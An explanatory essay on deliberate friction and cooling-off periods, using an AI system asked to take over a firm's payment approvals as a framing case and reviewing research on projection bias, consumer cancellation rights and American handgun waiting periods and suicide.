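# Deliberate friction and cooling-off periods as an alternative to serving or refusing a request

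## What deliberate friction is and how it changes a choice

Deliberate friction is a delay, extra step or limit that someone adds on purpose to an action that stays permitted. Governments have used it for decades. Several US states make people wait before they collect a gun they have bought, and *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experiment on how people make rules, lists similar waits for abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. Consumer law often lets a contract take effect at once but gives the buyer some days to cancel it. Software companies later added messages that interrupt people about to share an article, and limits on how many chats can receive a forwarded message at once.

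Designers of AI systems now face a similar choice. Suppose a firm asks its AI system to take over approving all payments. Two employees currently check each invoice and release the money. The system can comply and start paying suppliers by itself that afternoon, it can refuse, or it can agree to make the change after three days if a manager confirms the request again then.

### Why neither plain answer is comfortable

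The payments request is a small case of delegation of control, which means giving an AI system standing authority over decisions that people used to make. One such handover looks harmless, but if nearly every firm, ministry and household makes them, the result could be what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small, individually sensible handovers to AI. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also influence them without trying to, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose this second kind of influence. That also weakens the first, since people without wages have less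 to spend and less to bargain with. The paper argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing anything, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

The hypothesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume, sometimes without saying so, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. Still, the possibility is serious enough that instantly complying with every such request looks careless.

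Refusal has a different weakness. A provider that turned down the payments request would risk user defection, which is when people leave a product for a rival because of its friction or refusals. The firm could switch to a competitor that accepts the request, so the provider would lose a customer and the payments would still end up under AI control. How readily users leave is an empirical question, as is the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competition will push firms towards such handovers. But providers have a clear incentive to limit refusals, because turning down thousands of requests that look like ordinary office administration would put far more business at risk than turning down a few that almost everyone thinks are dangerous. A three-day wait inconveniences the customer much less than a refusal, so it should provoke fewer departures, though it will also prevent fewer handovers.

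### Four features that separate one design from another

Timing matters most. A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before an action takes effect. A right to cancel gives a buyer a fixed time after making a contract to undo it without giving a reason. Lawyers and economists confusingly call both of these cooling-off periods, although inertia has opposite effects in the two cases. If a waiting period ends with a confirmation, a buyer who loses interest can do nothing and the purchase lapses. A buyer who loses interest after signing a contract has to write a letter or send back the goods, or the contract stands.

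Designs also differ in the burden they impose. A waiting period takes time. A share prompt, a message that interrupts someone about to post or share but lets them continue, takes a few seconds and a tap. An engagement gate takes more effort because it opens a function only after the user has done some relevant thinking or work, however long that takes. In the payments case, an engagement gate might require the manager to decide which of ten sample invoices the system should hold back for a human. A forwarding limit caps how many chats a message can be sent on to at once, which reduces its reach but adds almost no time or effort.

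Friction also differs in who can waive it. The user can dismiss a share prompt, while a legislature may write exemptions into a waiting period or allow none. Friction that users can waive is easy to tolerate but also easy to ignore, especially through habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. If nobody can waive the friction, people are tempted to find a way around it. For example, a user who reaches a forwarding limit can copy the text and paste it into a new message.

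Finally, friction may be designed to prevent one person's mistake or to limit the combined effect of many people's choices. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) gives easy mortgage credit before the American housing crash as an example of the second. Each loan was simple to get, and together the loans left many owners owing more than their homes were worth. People may be grateful afterwards for friction that saves them from a mistake, but they have no reason to be grateful when it slows them to limit a combined effect, because they have made no mistake.

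| Design | Acts | Main cost | Who can waive it | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | before the action takes effect | time | whoever the rule exempts | one person's mistake |
| Right to cancel | after the contract | little, unless the buyer uses it | the buyer, by doing nothing | one person's mistake |
| Share prompt | before posting | a few seconds | the user, with a tap | a mistake, and its spread to others |
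| Forwarding limit | before sending | reach | nobody inside the app | the combined effect |
| Engagement gate | before a function opens | effort | nobody; the user does the work | one person's mistake |

A three-day wait before an AI system takes over a firm's payments counts as a waiting period in this scheme, but its target is less clear. It could protect the firm from a bad decision, or protect everyone else from the combined effect of many such decisions. A design that does one well may not do the other at all.

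### Three ways friction can work

A delay can work by giving an impulse time to fade. The manager may have made the request on the last day of the quarter, with four hundred unpaid invoices on the desk, and may no longer want to be rid of the whole task three days later, when the backlog is gone.

Friction can also work through effort alone. Any extra step deters people who care little about the action, whether or not it changes how they feel about it. This filters people by how much they want something, not by how wise they are to want it. A required form, for example, stops a lukewarm manager with a good plan but not an enthusiastic manager with a bad one.

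The remaining mechanism is attention. A prompt can show the manager something they had overlooked, for example that the system could also pay new suppliers whom nobody has vetted. The length of the interruption hardly matters here. In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview, the law professor Brett Frischmann describes this kind of friction as "raising the salience of considerations" that people would otherwise miss. Frischmann treats slowness only as a means. Towns, for example, put speed bumps on only some residential streets and use other measures on highways.

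Chen and Schmidt similarly distinguish friction that helps people control an impulse from friction that interrupts automatic behaviour. Their category of "positive friction" is wider than deliberate friction because it also includes prompts to act, such as Tesla's requirement that drivers keep hold of the wheel while Autosteer is on.

These mechanisms fail under different conditions, so it matters which one a design relies on. A waiting period meant to let an impulse fade works only if the person decides again at the end, when they are calmer. A prompt meant to make users pay attention stops working once they no longer read it.

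### Projection bias

Why would people need a wait at all? If the manager knows that the end-of-quarter mood will pass, they can allow for it. The standard answer in economics is that people know their feelings will change but underestimate by how much. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, named this tendency projection bias and gave it a formula. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, anger or enthusiasm. A person now in state s′ predicts their satisfaction in a future state s as

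ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′).

The number α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the person correctly predicts how they will feel tomorrow, and at 1, they expect to feel exactly as they do today. Values in between give a blend of the two predictions.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch, when they would probably be full, or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. Some were hungry when they chose and others were full. Among those who would be full at delivery, 26% of the people who were full when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who were hungry. Among those who would be hungry at delivery, the figures were 56% and 78%. People took next week's appetite into account, but their current appetite still affected the choice. Since hunger is such a familiar feeling,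 this suggests that experience does not cure the bias. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite a bargaining experiment in which people learned over five rounds to correct their bids for one object, then made the same error again when the experimenters replaced it with another.

When people have only one chance to buy, the bias can make them too willing on a good day or too reluctant on a bad one. Repeated chances make overbuying more likely, because someone who declines can still buy later, while a purchase is usually hard to undo. For example, a tent that will last 100 days of use, worth 1 a day on average, is not worth buying at a price of 120. But if α is one half and the buyer visits the shop on a sunny day, when a day's use feels worth 1.5, the tent seems to be worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 × 0.5 = 125, and they buy it. One such day is enough, however many times they declined on dull days. Loewenstein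 and colleagues see this asymmetry as a source of impulse purchases and cooling-off laws as a remedy, since a right to cancel makes the purchase reversible too. That right may also discourage sellers from stirring up enthusiasm, because buyers can return the tent when it fades.

### The case for mild paternalism

Projection bias gives governments a reason to interfere in people's choices. The usual objection is that adults should be free to make their own mistakes. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) tries to meet that objection with a principle it calls asymmetric paternalism. A rule is asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who are making an error and does little or no harm to people who are not. The paper applies this test to retirement saving, consumer protection and family law, and finds that some existing rules already pass it.

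A rule is worth having when p·B is larger than (1 − p)·C plus the cost of running it, where p is the share of people making a mistake, B is what each of them gains from the rule, and C is what each of the others loses. Suppose a three-day wait spares a mistaken firm a loss of 5,000 and costs every other firm 100 in delayed savings. Ignoring administrative costs, the wait is worthwhile if about one request in fifty is a mistake. Friction is attractive next to prohibition because well-advised firms lose only three days of the gains they expected from the change, whereas a ban would deprive them of all those gains.

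It is hard to estimate how many people are choosing by mistake, because someone acting on impulse and someone acting on a settled preference may make the same purchase. Critics of deliberate friction also object that mild rules accumulate. Accepting the principle behind one rule makes the next easier to pass, and over time people may give up more freedom than they would have agreed to all at once. The argument about gradual disempowerment has the same structure.

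### A model of a fading impulse

A toy model, invented for this text and fitted to no data, makes the logic of a waiting period exact. Let a choice have a lasting value L and a passing value P that decays at rate k. After a wait of T days the person goes ahead if

L + P·e^(−kT) > 0.

Suppose an action is a mistake for someone in the long run, with L = −2, but they feel a strong pull towards it now, with P = 10, and the pull halves every day. With no wait, the action seems to be worth 8, and the person acts. It seems to be worth 3 after one day, 0.5 after two and −0.75 after three. A wait shorter than 2.3 days therefore only delays the action, while a longer one stops it.

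In general the wait has to last log₂(P/|L|) half-lives, so an impulse twice as strong needs only one more half-life. But when the lasting value is only slightly negative, even a faint remnant of the impulse can outweigh it, and with L = −0.1 the required wait rises to almost a week. Waits of practical length are therefore better at preventing actions that people would clearly regret than at preventing marginal ones.

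For someone with L = 5 and the same impulse, the action seems to be worth 15 today and 6.25 in three days, and it will never seem to be worth less than 5. This person acts with or without a wait. The model predicts that waits of any length do little against lasting motives. Many reasons for giving work to an AI system are lasting. If the firm wants automatic payments because they save two salaries, it will still have that reason after the wait.

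The other two mechanisms also fit this model. Adding friction F changes the condition to L + P·e^(−kT) > F, which deters anyone whose remaining value lies between zero and F. A prompt that works through attention changes the person's estimate of L itself. If a manager believed that L was 5 and then learns of a fraud risk worth −8, L becomes −3, and a wait that would not have changed the decision before the prompt now will.

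The model leaves out at least two things. It treats the passing value as an illusion, but that value may be real. Someone who wants an ice cream on a hot afternoon gains nothing if the request is approved in November, and a firm that needs its payments automated because both clerks are ill has a good reason, though a temporary one. A wait filters out urgent needs like these along with foolish impulses. The model also assumes that nothing renews the impulse, but P will rise again if the invoices pile up on day three.

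Laboratory evidence on fading is mixed. Economists often study it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer therefore costs the responder money, and anger is a natural explanation for why so many people do it. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that responders who answered at once accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while those who had to wait about ten minutes accepted 60–80%.

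A 24-hour wait had mixed results in a large internet experiment that Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler reported in 2015. The wait reduced rejections when players were dividing tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, but when they were dividing cash, rejections were more common to begin with and stayed common after a day. If anger simply faded, a day should reduce rejections at least as much as ten minutes. Perhaps a good part of the rejections in the cash game expressed a settled view about fairness, or perhaps people use a delay differently at home than in a laboratory. Either way, the success of a ten-minute wait in one setting is weak grounds for predicting what a wait will do in another.

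### What happens when the seller responds

When the choice is a purchase, the seller can also change the price. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) models a single firm selling a product that customers will use one period after buying it. On any day a customer is either keen or not keen, and customers have projection bias, so keen ones overestimate how much they will enjoy the product and the others underestimate it. The firm knows this and can either set a high price and sell only to keen customers, who on average will be disappointed, or set a low price and sell to everybody.

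The paper compares two remedies: a waiting period, after which the customer must confirm the purchase, and a right to return the product for a full refund just before using it. An example with invented numbers shows how each works. Suppose the product is worth 10 to a keen customer and 2 to one who is not keen, both moods are equally likely each day, and α is one half. The true average value is 6, but a keen customer predicts 8 and one who is not keen predicts 4.

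| Cost of making the product | No policy | Waiting period | Right to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | price 8, average loss 1 | price 4, average gain 2 | price 10, no gain or loss |
| 3.2 | price 8, average loss 1 | price 8, average loss 0.5 | price 10, no gain or loss |

(Gains and losses are per potential customer, counting those who do not buy.)

Without any policy, the firm charges 8, and the keen half of the market pays that for something worth 6. A waiting period requires customers to be keen twice, which shrinks the high-price market from a half to a quarter. At a production cost of 2.4, the firm then earns 1.4 per potential customer by selling to that quarter at 8, and 1.6 by selling to everybody at 4, so it cuts the price and customers gain. A right to return helps them less here. People decide with the product in front of them and nobody keeps something they do not want, but the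 firm can charge the keen ones the full 10, so customers neither lose nor gain.

If the production cost rises to 3.2, the ranking reverses. Selling cheaply to everybody is no longer profitable, so under the waiting period the firm keeps the price at 8, and customers who are keen both before and after the wait still overpay. The right to return reduces the loss to zero. In some cases neither policy helps. If the firm was already pricing for everybody, a waiting period may only make people wait for something they were right to buy, and a right to return can leave customers exactly as well off as before, not counting postage. Michel and Stenzel conclude that neither policy is better in general and that neither is sure to help consumers. *Model-based evaluation of cooling-off policies* (2021), the journal version, keeps that conclusion.

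The result depends on a monopolist that understands its customers' bias, and on moods that change independently from one period to the next. Competition would probably hold the price down and leave less for either policy to correct. But even under many other assumptions, the effect of friction depends on how the seller responds to it, and a study that only counts customers who change their minds can miss most of that effect. In Michel and Stenzel's model, knowing whether sales rose or fell is enough to tell whether a waiting period helped consumers. For a right to return, a researcher may also need to know the size of the whole market, which is seldom known.

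### Friction that serves the seller

Sellers also add friction, and much of it protects only them. Behavioural economists call this sludge, meaning delay or effort that stands between people and something they want or are owed, to the benefit of whoever put it there. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call during office hours to cancel. Sellers often pair sludge with an unusually easy way to buy or sign up. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one-click shopping, sales hype and pressure to decide on the spot as ways for sellers to profit from a temporary mood. They also discuss data from three New England health clubs, where members on a flat monthly fee paid $17 a visit although the clubs offered a contract at $10 a visit, and where members put off cancelling, which gives a club little reason to make cancelling easier.

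A delay that protects the user can look the same on the screen as one that obstructs them, so a better test is who gains when the user gives up halfway. The seller loses a sale when a shopper abandons a purchase during a waiting period, but keeps the money when a subscriber abandons a cancellation. Some designs fall in between, such as a confirmation screen that mainly serves to shift the blame to the user if something goes wrong.

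In the invoice example, the test is easiest to apply to a request to undo the change. The provider asked the firm to wait three days and confirm before the AI system took over payments. Suppose that a year later the firm wants its own employees to approve payments again. If that request also requires a three-day wait, a form and a second confirmation, the provider has built sludge, and any firm that gives up on the form leaves its payments with the AI system.

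## Waiting periods before buying a firearm

When someone buys a gun from a licensed American dealer, they fill in a federal form and the dealer runs a background check, which usually takes minutes. In most states the buyer can then take the gun home. In states with a waiting period, the dealer must keep the gun for a fixed number of days, and the buyer has to come back for it. The second trip has much the same effect as asking the buyer to confirm the purchase, since a buyer who has lost interest can just stay away.

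Most waiting periods are short, typically two to seven days according to Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that, as of January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for all firearms and four states had one for certain types, such as handguns. It gives lengths of 3 to 14 days. Some states instead require a permit to buy a handgun, which delays the purchase as a side effect because officials take time to issue the permit.

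Legislatures usually exempt some buyers. Florida waives its wait for people who hold a permit to carry a gun (Guns & Ammo, 2020). New Mexico's seven-day wait, in force since 2024, does not apply to people with a concealed-carry licence, licensed dealers, the police or sales between close relatives. Exempting permit holders makes sense if the wait is meant to keep a gun away from someone in a crisis, because a permit holder very probably has a gun already. Many waits also cover only handguns, so a buyer can get a rifle without waiting.

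From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act imposed a wait on handgun purchases in much of the country by giving local police up to five business days to check each buyer. An instant computerised check then replaced this arrangement, and many states dropped their waits. Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025) counts 23 states, plus the District of Columbia, that already had waits in 1992. Researchers can therefore study states that gained a wait, lost one, always had one or never had one of their own.

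### Why suicide is the clearest test

A wait can prevent a death if the buyer's intention is temporary, they have no other gun, and they do not turn to something equally lethal in the meantime. Suicide meets these conditions more often than homicide does. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research showing that intense suicidal thinking lasts only a few hours on average. If suicidal intent is an impulse that fades, even a two-day wait would outlast most such episodes.

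The chance of surviving a suicide attempt also depends heavily on the method. The Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control, cites a study of the years 2007 to 2014 in which fewer than 9% of all suicide attempts were fatal, compared with 90% of attempts with a gun. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents* (Lindsey, Brooks Stephens and colleagues, 2026) also puts the fatality rate for firearms above 90%. Someone without a gun during a suicidal crisis is therefore much more likely to survive it. The potential benefit is large because firearms accounted for 27,300 of the 49,316 suicides in the United States in 2023.

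The link between a purchase and a death is looser for homicide, because the killer may have stolen or borrowed the gun, or bought it years before. A waiting period may still prevent a killing when someone tries to buy a gun in a rage after a fight, but it can affect only killings that follow a recent purchase from a dealer.

States don't adopt waiting periods at random, so nearly all the evidence comes from a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the death rate changed in states that adopted a waiting period, then subtract the change over the same years in states that did not. The result is the effect of the law, provided that death rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

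Researchers usually look at suicides by other means as well. If those rise as firearm suicides fall, the wait may only have changed how people died.

### The Brady Act and the dispute over homicide

Luca and colleagues collected every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014, a span in which 44 states (counting the District of Columbia) had a wait at some point. Their model is

ln(r) = α + λ + β·W + γ·B + δ·X + ε,

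where r is the rate of gun homicide or gun suicide in a given state and year. The term α is a fixed level for each state, λ is a shift common to all states in that year, W is 1 if a wait was in force, and B is 1 if dealers had to run background checks. X stands for other influences such as poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The number of interest is β. A value of −0.19, for example, means that a wait cuts the rate by about 17%, since e^(−0.19) is roughly 0.83.

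They found that gun homicides fell by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11%, depending on the control variables. Because states may adopt waits when violence is about to change anyway, they also looked only at 1990 to 1998, a period in which the Brady Act forced waits on states that had not chosen them. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by 6%.

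The homicide result held up in every version of the model, but the suicide result disappeared when Luca and colleagues allowed each state to have its own long-run trend. In some versions, suicides by other means rose enough to offset part of the fall in gun suicides.

Griffin Edwards and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year later. They found that delays in buying a handgun reduced firearm suicides by 2 to 5% and had no detectable effect on homicide, according to Rohan's (2018) summary for the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Both teams compared states over time, so the disagreement must come from details such as which years they covered and how they classified each law.

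States are hard to classify because some already had a background check and a delay before the Brady Act, and others avoided the federal wait by setting up an instant check. Luca and colleagues count 19 states that had a wait only because of the act, Healthcare Economist's timeline gives 21, and Donohue and colleagues write that 29 states adopted one. Luca and colleagues also classify 16 states differently from Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, who published the first well-known study of the act in 2000. Luca's team attributes the clear homicide effect it finds in the same years to this reclassification.

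There are two reasons to doubt the 17%. Homicide fell steeply across the country in the 1990s, at different speeds in different places, and Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for changes in policing or drug use. The effect is also surprisingly large. A wait of a few days could prevent one gun homicide in six only if at least that share of killings depended on a recent purchase that the wait could delay or discourage. Researchers quoted in Guns & Ammo consider this unlikely, because many killers get their guns through theft or private contacts. The estimate is consistent across two samples, which counts in its favour, but the effect on homicide remains unsettled.

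### Younger and older adults

If waiting periods work by letting an impulse fade, they should help the most impulsive people most. Donohue and colleagues tested this by comparing age groups, using death records from 1987 to 2019 for counties with about 85% of the American population. They counted both waiting periods and permit requirements as purchase delays.

Donohue and colleagues also changed the statistical method. The usual model, including the one above, pools all states and years, so it sometimes uses states that adopted a law early as the comparison group for states that adopted it later. If the law's effect in the early states is still growing, the model counts that growth as part of the normal trend, which makes its estimate for the later states wrong. Donohue and colleagues instead built a separate ten-year dataset around each change in the law. In each one, they compared the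 affected counties only with counties whose law stayed the same throughout, then averaged the results across all the datasets.

| Age group | Usual method | Separate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 21 and over | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| 21–34 | −9.5% | −6.1% |
| 35–54 | −10.3% | −2.7% |
| 55 and over | −5.7% | −2.4% |

(Changes in firearm suicides after a purchase delay, from Donohue and colleagues.)

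The stricter method roughly halves the overall effect, which suggests that earlier studies, including the one by Luca and colleagues, may have overstated the benefit. The estimate for all adults is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The estimate for people aged 21 to 34 is significant at the usual 5% level, while those for the two older groups are statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2024), a revised version of the paper, estimates the fall among young adults at 6.6%.

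A significant result for one group and insignificant results for two others do not prove that the groups differ. The gap between young and middle-aged adults is 3.4 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance. Donohue and colleagues offer better evidence by estimating the effect separately for every age from 21 to 85. The line fitted to those estimates goes from a reduction of about 9% for the youngest adults to zero at around age 75, and its slope is highly significant.

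The researchers also compared firearm suicides with arrests for drunk driving, their gauge of risky behaviour in each county. If young people had become more cautious in the places that adopted delays, both figures should have dropped. Firearm suicides among young adults fell by about 10% relative to those arrests. The researchers found no rise in suicides by other means, so the delays appear to have prevented deaths.

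### Counties near a state line

People may evade a state's waiting period by driving to a state without one, so researchers can look for evasion by comparing counties near such states with those farther away. Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, studied county death records from 1991 to 2019 and found that waits reduced firearm suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. They found no statistically significant reduction in counties within 50 miles of a state without a wait, and the whole effect came from counties farther away.

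The two averages are consistent. Firearms are used in a little over half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in firearm suicides should reduce the total by nearly 3% if nobody switches to another method. The measured fall was 2%, so some people may have switched, but not most.

The lack of a significant reduction in border counties is harder to interpret. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, presume that people near the line buy their guns on the other side. But federal law requires a dealer selling a handgun to a resident of another state to ship it to a dealer in the buyer's home state, where the wait applies. A border resident could still buy a rifle across the line in some cases, lie about where they live, or get a gun from a friend or private seller there. Border counties may also differ from inland ones in how many households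 already own guns, and a small reduction could have gone undetected, especially in a subset of the data. Evasion is a likely explanation, but nobody has traced the purchases to confirm it.

The finding still matters for the design of any wait, because if evasion explains it, an hour's drive is enough to cancel most of the benefit, even for a purchase that people supposedly make on impulse. A national average would then also understate what a wait could do if neighbouring states had one too.

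### What happened when Wisconsin repealed its wait

Wisconsin abolished its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that the repeal raised the monthly rate of handgun suicide by an average of 0.11 per 100,000 residents, or about 30%, over the next four years. The p-value is 0.046, which means that a result at least this extreme would have a 4.6% probability if the repeal had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05.

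The estimate depends heavily on the method. To study a single state, researchers often build a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states that closely tracked the real one before the law changed. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the change. This did not work for Wisconsin. In 73 of the 161 months before the repeal, it had the highest handgun suicide rate of any state Powell could use, so no weighted average of the others could match it in those months.

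Powell solves this by building a synthetic version of every state, including those that kept their waits. Suppose Wisconsin makes up 40% of synthetic Iowa. If the repeal adds 0.10 to Wisconsin's rate, synthetic Iowa's rate rises by 0.04 while real Iowa's stays the same. Dividing that gap by 40% gives the 0.10 effect in Wisconsin. Powell then averages the estimates from all the comparisons, giving more weight to those with a good fit.

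As a result, Wisconsin's own comparison carries only 10% of the weight. The rest comes almost entirely from three other states, whose estimates differ widely. The two with the most weight, 70% combined, imply increases of only about 11% and 18%. The third state and Wisconsin each imply an increase of about two thirds, which pulls the average up to 30%. Powell also names Indiana and Mississippi as two of the contributing states, but neither is among the paper's eight listed comparison states. This may be a labelling error, but it makes the calculation harder to follow.

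The estimate is in the same direction as those from the national studies, but its size is doubtful. A 30% increase from removing a two-day wait is several times what those studies would imply, and the p-value of 0.046 comes from one state and is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

### A larger estimate and its problems

The biggest recent estimate comes from a May 2026 paper by Hadah and colleagues. They used county records from 1959 to 2019 to compare ten states that adopted an explicit waiting period with thirteen that never did. Firearm suicides fell by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. They report larger falls among white people (37%) and adults 55 and over (40%).

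That last figure conflicts with the finding by Donohue and colleagues that the effect weakens with age. But it is weak evidence, because it is not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and the subgroup estimates are inconsistent with the overall result. White people made up well over half of the population throughout the period. If their rate had fallen by the reported 14.4 deaths per 100,000, the overall rate would have fallen by more than 7, not by 0.92, unless suicides among everyone else had risen sharply. Another calculation implies that each extra day of waiting reduces the rate among older adults by 5.63 per 100,000. Their average rate was 25, so a five-day wait would push it below zero.

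Hadah and colleagues advise caution about the size of these effects. They also note that legislatures often pass several gun laws together, so other laws may account for some of the 12%.

The results for repeals raise a more basic problem. In states that abolished their waiting periods, firearm suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%, so firearm suicides became a smaller share of the total. Repeal cannot easily explain this, because it makes guns easier to get without making other methods more available. If anything, some people should have switched to guns. It is more likely that something else, such as a worsening economy or drug problem, was raising suicide rates in those states and accounts for at least part of the rise in firearm suicides as well. Among adults aged 55 and over, firearm suicides fell by 5.1% after repeal, although the same paper estimates that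 this group benefits most from adoption.

The findings also changed considerably between drafts. An August 2025 version of the same paper by Hadah and Compta used a different estimator and found no significant effect on the population as a whole, with a central estimate of a fall of about 7%. After repeals, firearm suicides appeared to decrease slightly, though not significantly. The 2026 version reports that several estimators give similar results for adoption. But with only ten adopting states, a reasonable change of method can still change the results substantially.

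The paper's estimate of 3,000 lives saved a year needs a similar adjustment. It is about equal to 0.92 deaths per 100,000 applied to the entire American population, so it applies only if every state has a waiting period, and most do not.

### Separating waits from permits

Studies disagree partly because they define delay differently. A permit requirement slows a purchase, but it also screens buyers and may deter people who dislike paperwork. A study that combines permits with waiting periods cannot show how much of the effect comes from the delay alone.

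Two studies published in 2026 give separate estimates for each type of law, and their results disagree. Maple Goh and colleagues compared six types of state law with suicide rates from 1981 to 2024. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* reports that states with waiting periods had firearm suicide rates 13% lower, after adjustment for demographic, economic and crime differences. Rates were 7% lower in states that required handgun permits and 9% lower in states that required concealed-carry licences. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not support a causal conclusion.

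*State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates* (De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel, 2026) examined eight laws in 637 counties from 2000 to 2023. Five were associated with lower firearm suicide rates, including permit requirements (−6.7%), but waiting periods were not among them. This does not show that waiting periods are ineffective, because the data begin after the Brady Act's wait had ended. The study therefore misses the largest set of legal changes that other researchers rely on and has fewer changes from which to estimate an effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Goh and colleagues' 13% as the effect of waiting.

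| Study | What counts as a delay | Firearm suicides | Suicides by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | waits and permits | −7 to −11% | unclear, some signs of a rise |
| Edwards and colleagues | waits and other purchase delays | −2 to −5% | no significant rise |
| Donohue and colleagues | waits and permits | −3.3% | no change |
| Arnold and Priestley | waits | −5% | all suicides −2% |
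| Hadah and colleagues | explicit waits only | −12% | +0.6% |

Leaving aside the outliers, the most reasonable estimate seems to be that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides by roughly 3 to 5%. If that reduction applied to all firearm suicides in the country, there would be 800 to 1,400 fewer deaths a year. The likely benefit is modest in percentage terms but large for a rule that doesn't prohibit anyone from buying a gun.

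RAND, a research organisation, spent ten years grading studies of American gun laws. Its 2020 review, which Powell quotes, found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides. "Moderate" is one step below RAND's top grade, "supportive". According to a summary by We Are The Mighty, laws on storing guns safely away from children earned the top grade in the final edition (RAND, 2026), which was published in January and draws on 207 studies.

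The evidence is less clear on how long a wait should be. Hadah and colleagues estimate that each additional day reduces firearm suicides by 0.74%, but their model assumes that every day has the same effect. If most suicidal crises pass within hours, the first day or two should account for most of the lives saved, and a fourteen-day wait should save few more than a seven-day one. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries* reports that waits of two to seven days appear most effective, which fits this pattern.

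### People who already own a gun

A waiting period does very little for someone who already has a loaded gun within reach, because it delays only the next purchase. NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* (2024) makes the same point about the findings of Donohue and colleagues, noting that delays should have a smaller effect where people already have access to firearms.

Waits may therefore have had more effect on young adults only because fewer of them had guns at home, not because they were more impulsive. Donohue and colleagues checked this with survey estimates of household gun ownership by state and age group. Delays did have less effect where more households owned guns, with each additional percentage point of ownership weakening the effect by about 0.2 points. At the average ownership level of 37%, their model implies a fall of roughly 8% among young adults.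 After this adjustment, the effect still appeared to weaken with age, but the differences between age groups were no longer statistically significant. The data do not support the ownership explanation, but they are too coarse to rule it out.

Existing gun ownership also limits how much a waiting period can reduce firearm suicides. For a wait to reduce them by 5%, at least 5% of those deaths must otherwise have involved a gun that the wait would have delayed or that the buyer would never have collected. A 12% reduction requires at least 12%. This makes the large estimates for white people and older adults more surprising, since both groups are especially likely to own guns already. Hadah and colleagues suggest that some owners buy an additional gun during a crisis and that delaying that purchase helps, but they offer no direct evidence for this.

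Under the asymmetric paternalism test that Camerer and colleagues proposed, existing owners are people who gain almost nothing from the rule but bear its burden, usually a second trip to the shop. Exempting them would remove that burden with little loss of protection, but a state without a register of owners has no simple way to identify them. A carry permit is a convenient substitute. The exemption does not help a first-time buyer who urgently needs protection, for example from a violent former partner, and for whom the delay may be dangerous.

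### The constitutional dispute

American courts are now deciding whether states may impose these waits, and the evidence on suicide plays almost no part in their reasoning. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges not to weigh the benefits of a gun law against its burdens. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms.

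On 19 August 2025, in *Ortega v. Grisham*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held by two votes to one that New Mexico's seven-day wait was probably unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that a right to keep and bear arms includes a right to acquire them, and that the state had found no early American law that made everybody wait in case some buyers were acting on impulse. New Mexico had pointed to old laws that kept guns from people who were drunk, but the majority thought these too different because they applied to people who were actually intoxicated and not to every customer.

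The dissenting judge relied on the Supreme Court's statement that conditions on the commercial sale of arms are presumptively lawful. On this view, a waiting period is an ordinary condition of sale, like a background check, unless a state uses it to deny people guns altogether. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a short delay restricts the right itself or only regulates how shops sell guns. The historical argument is difficult for both sides because eighteenth-century buyers seldom faced a legal delay but also could not buy a modern handgun within minutes.

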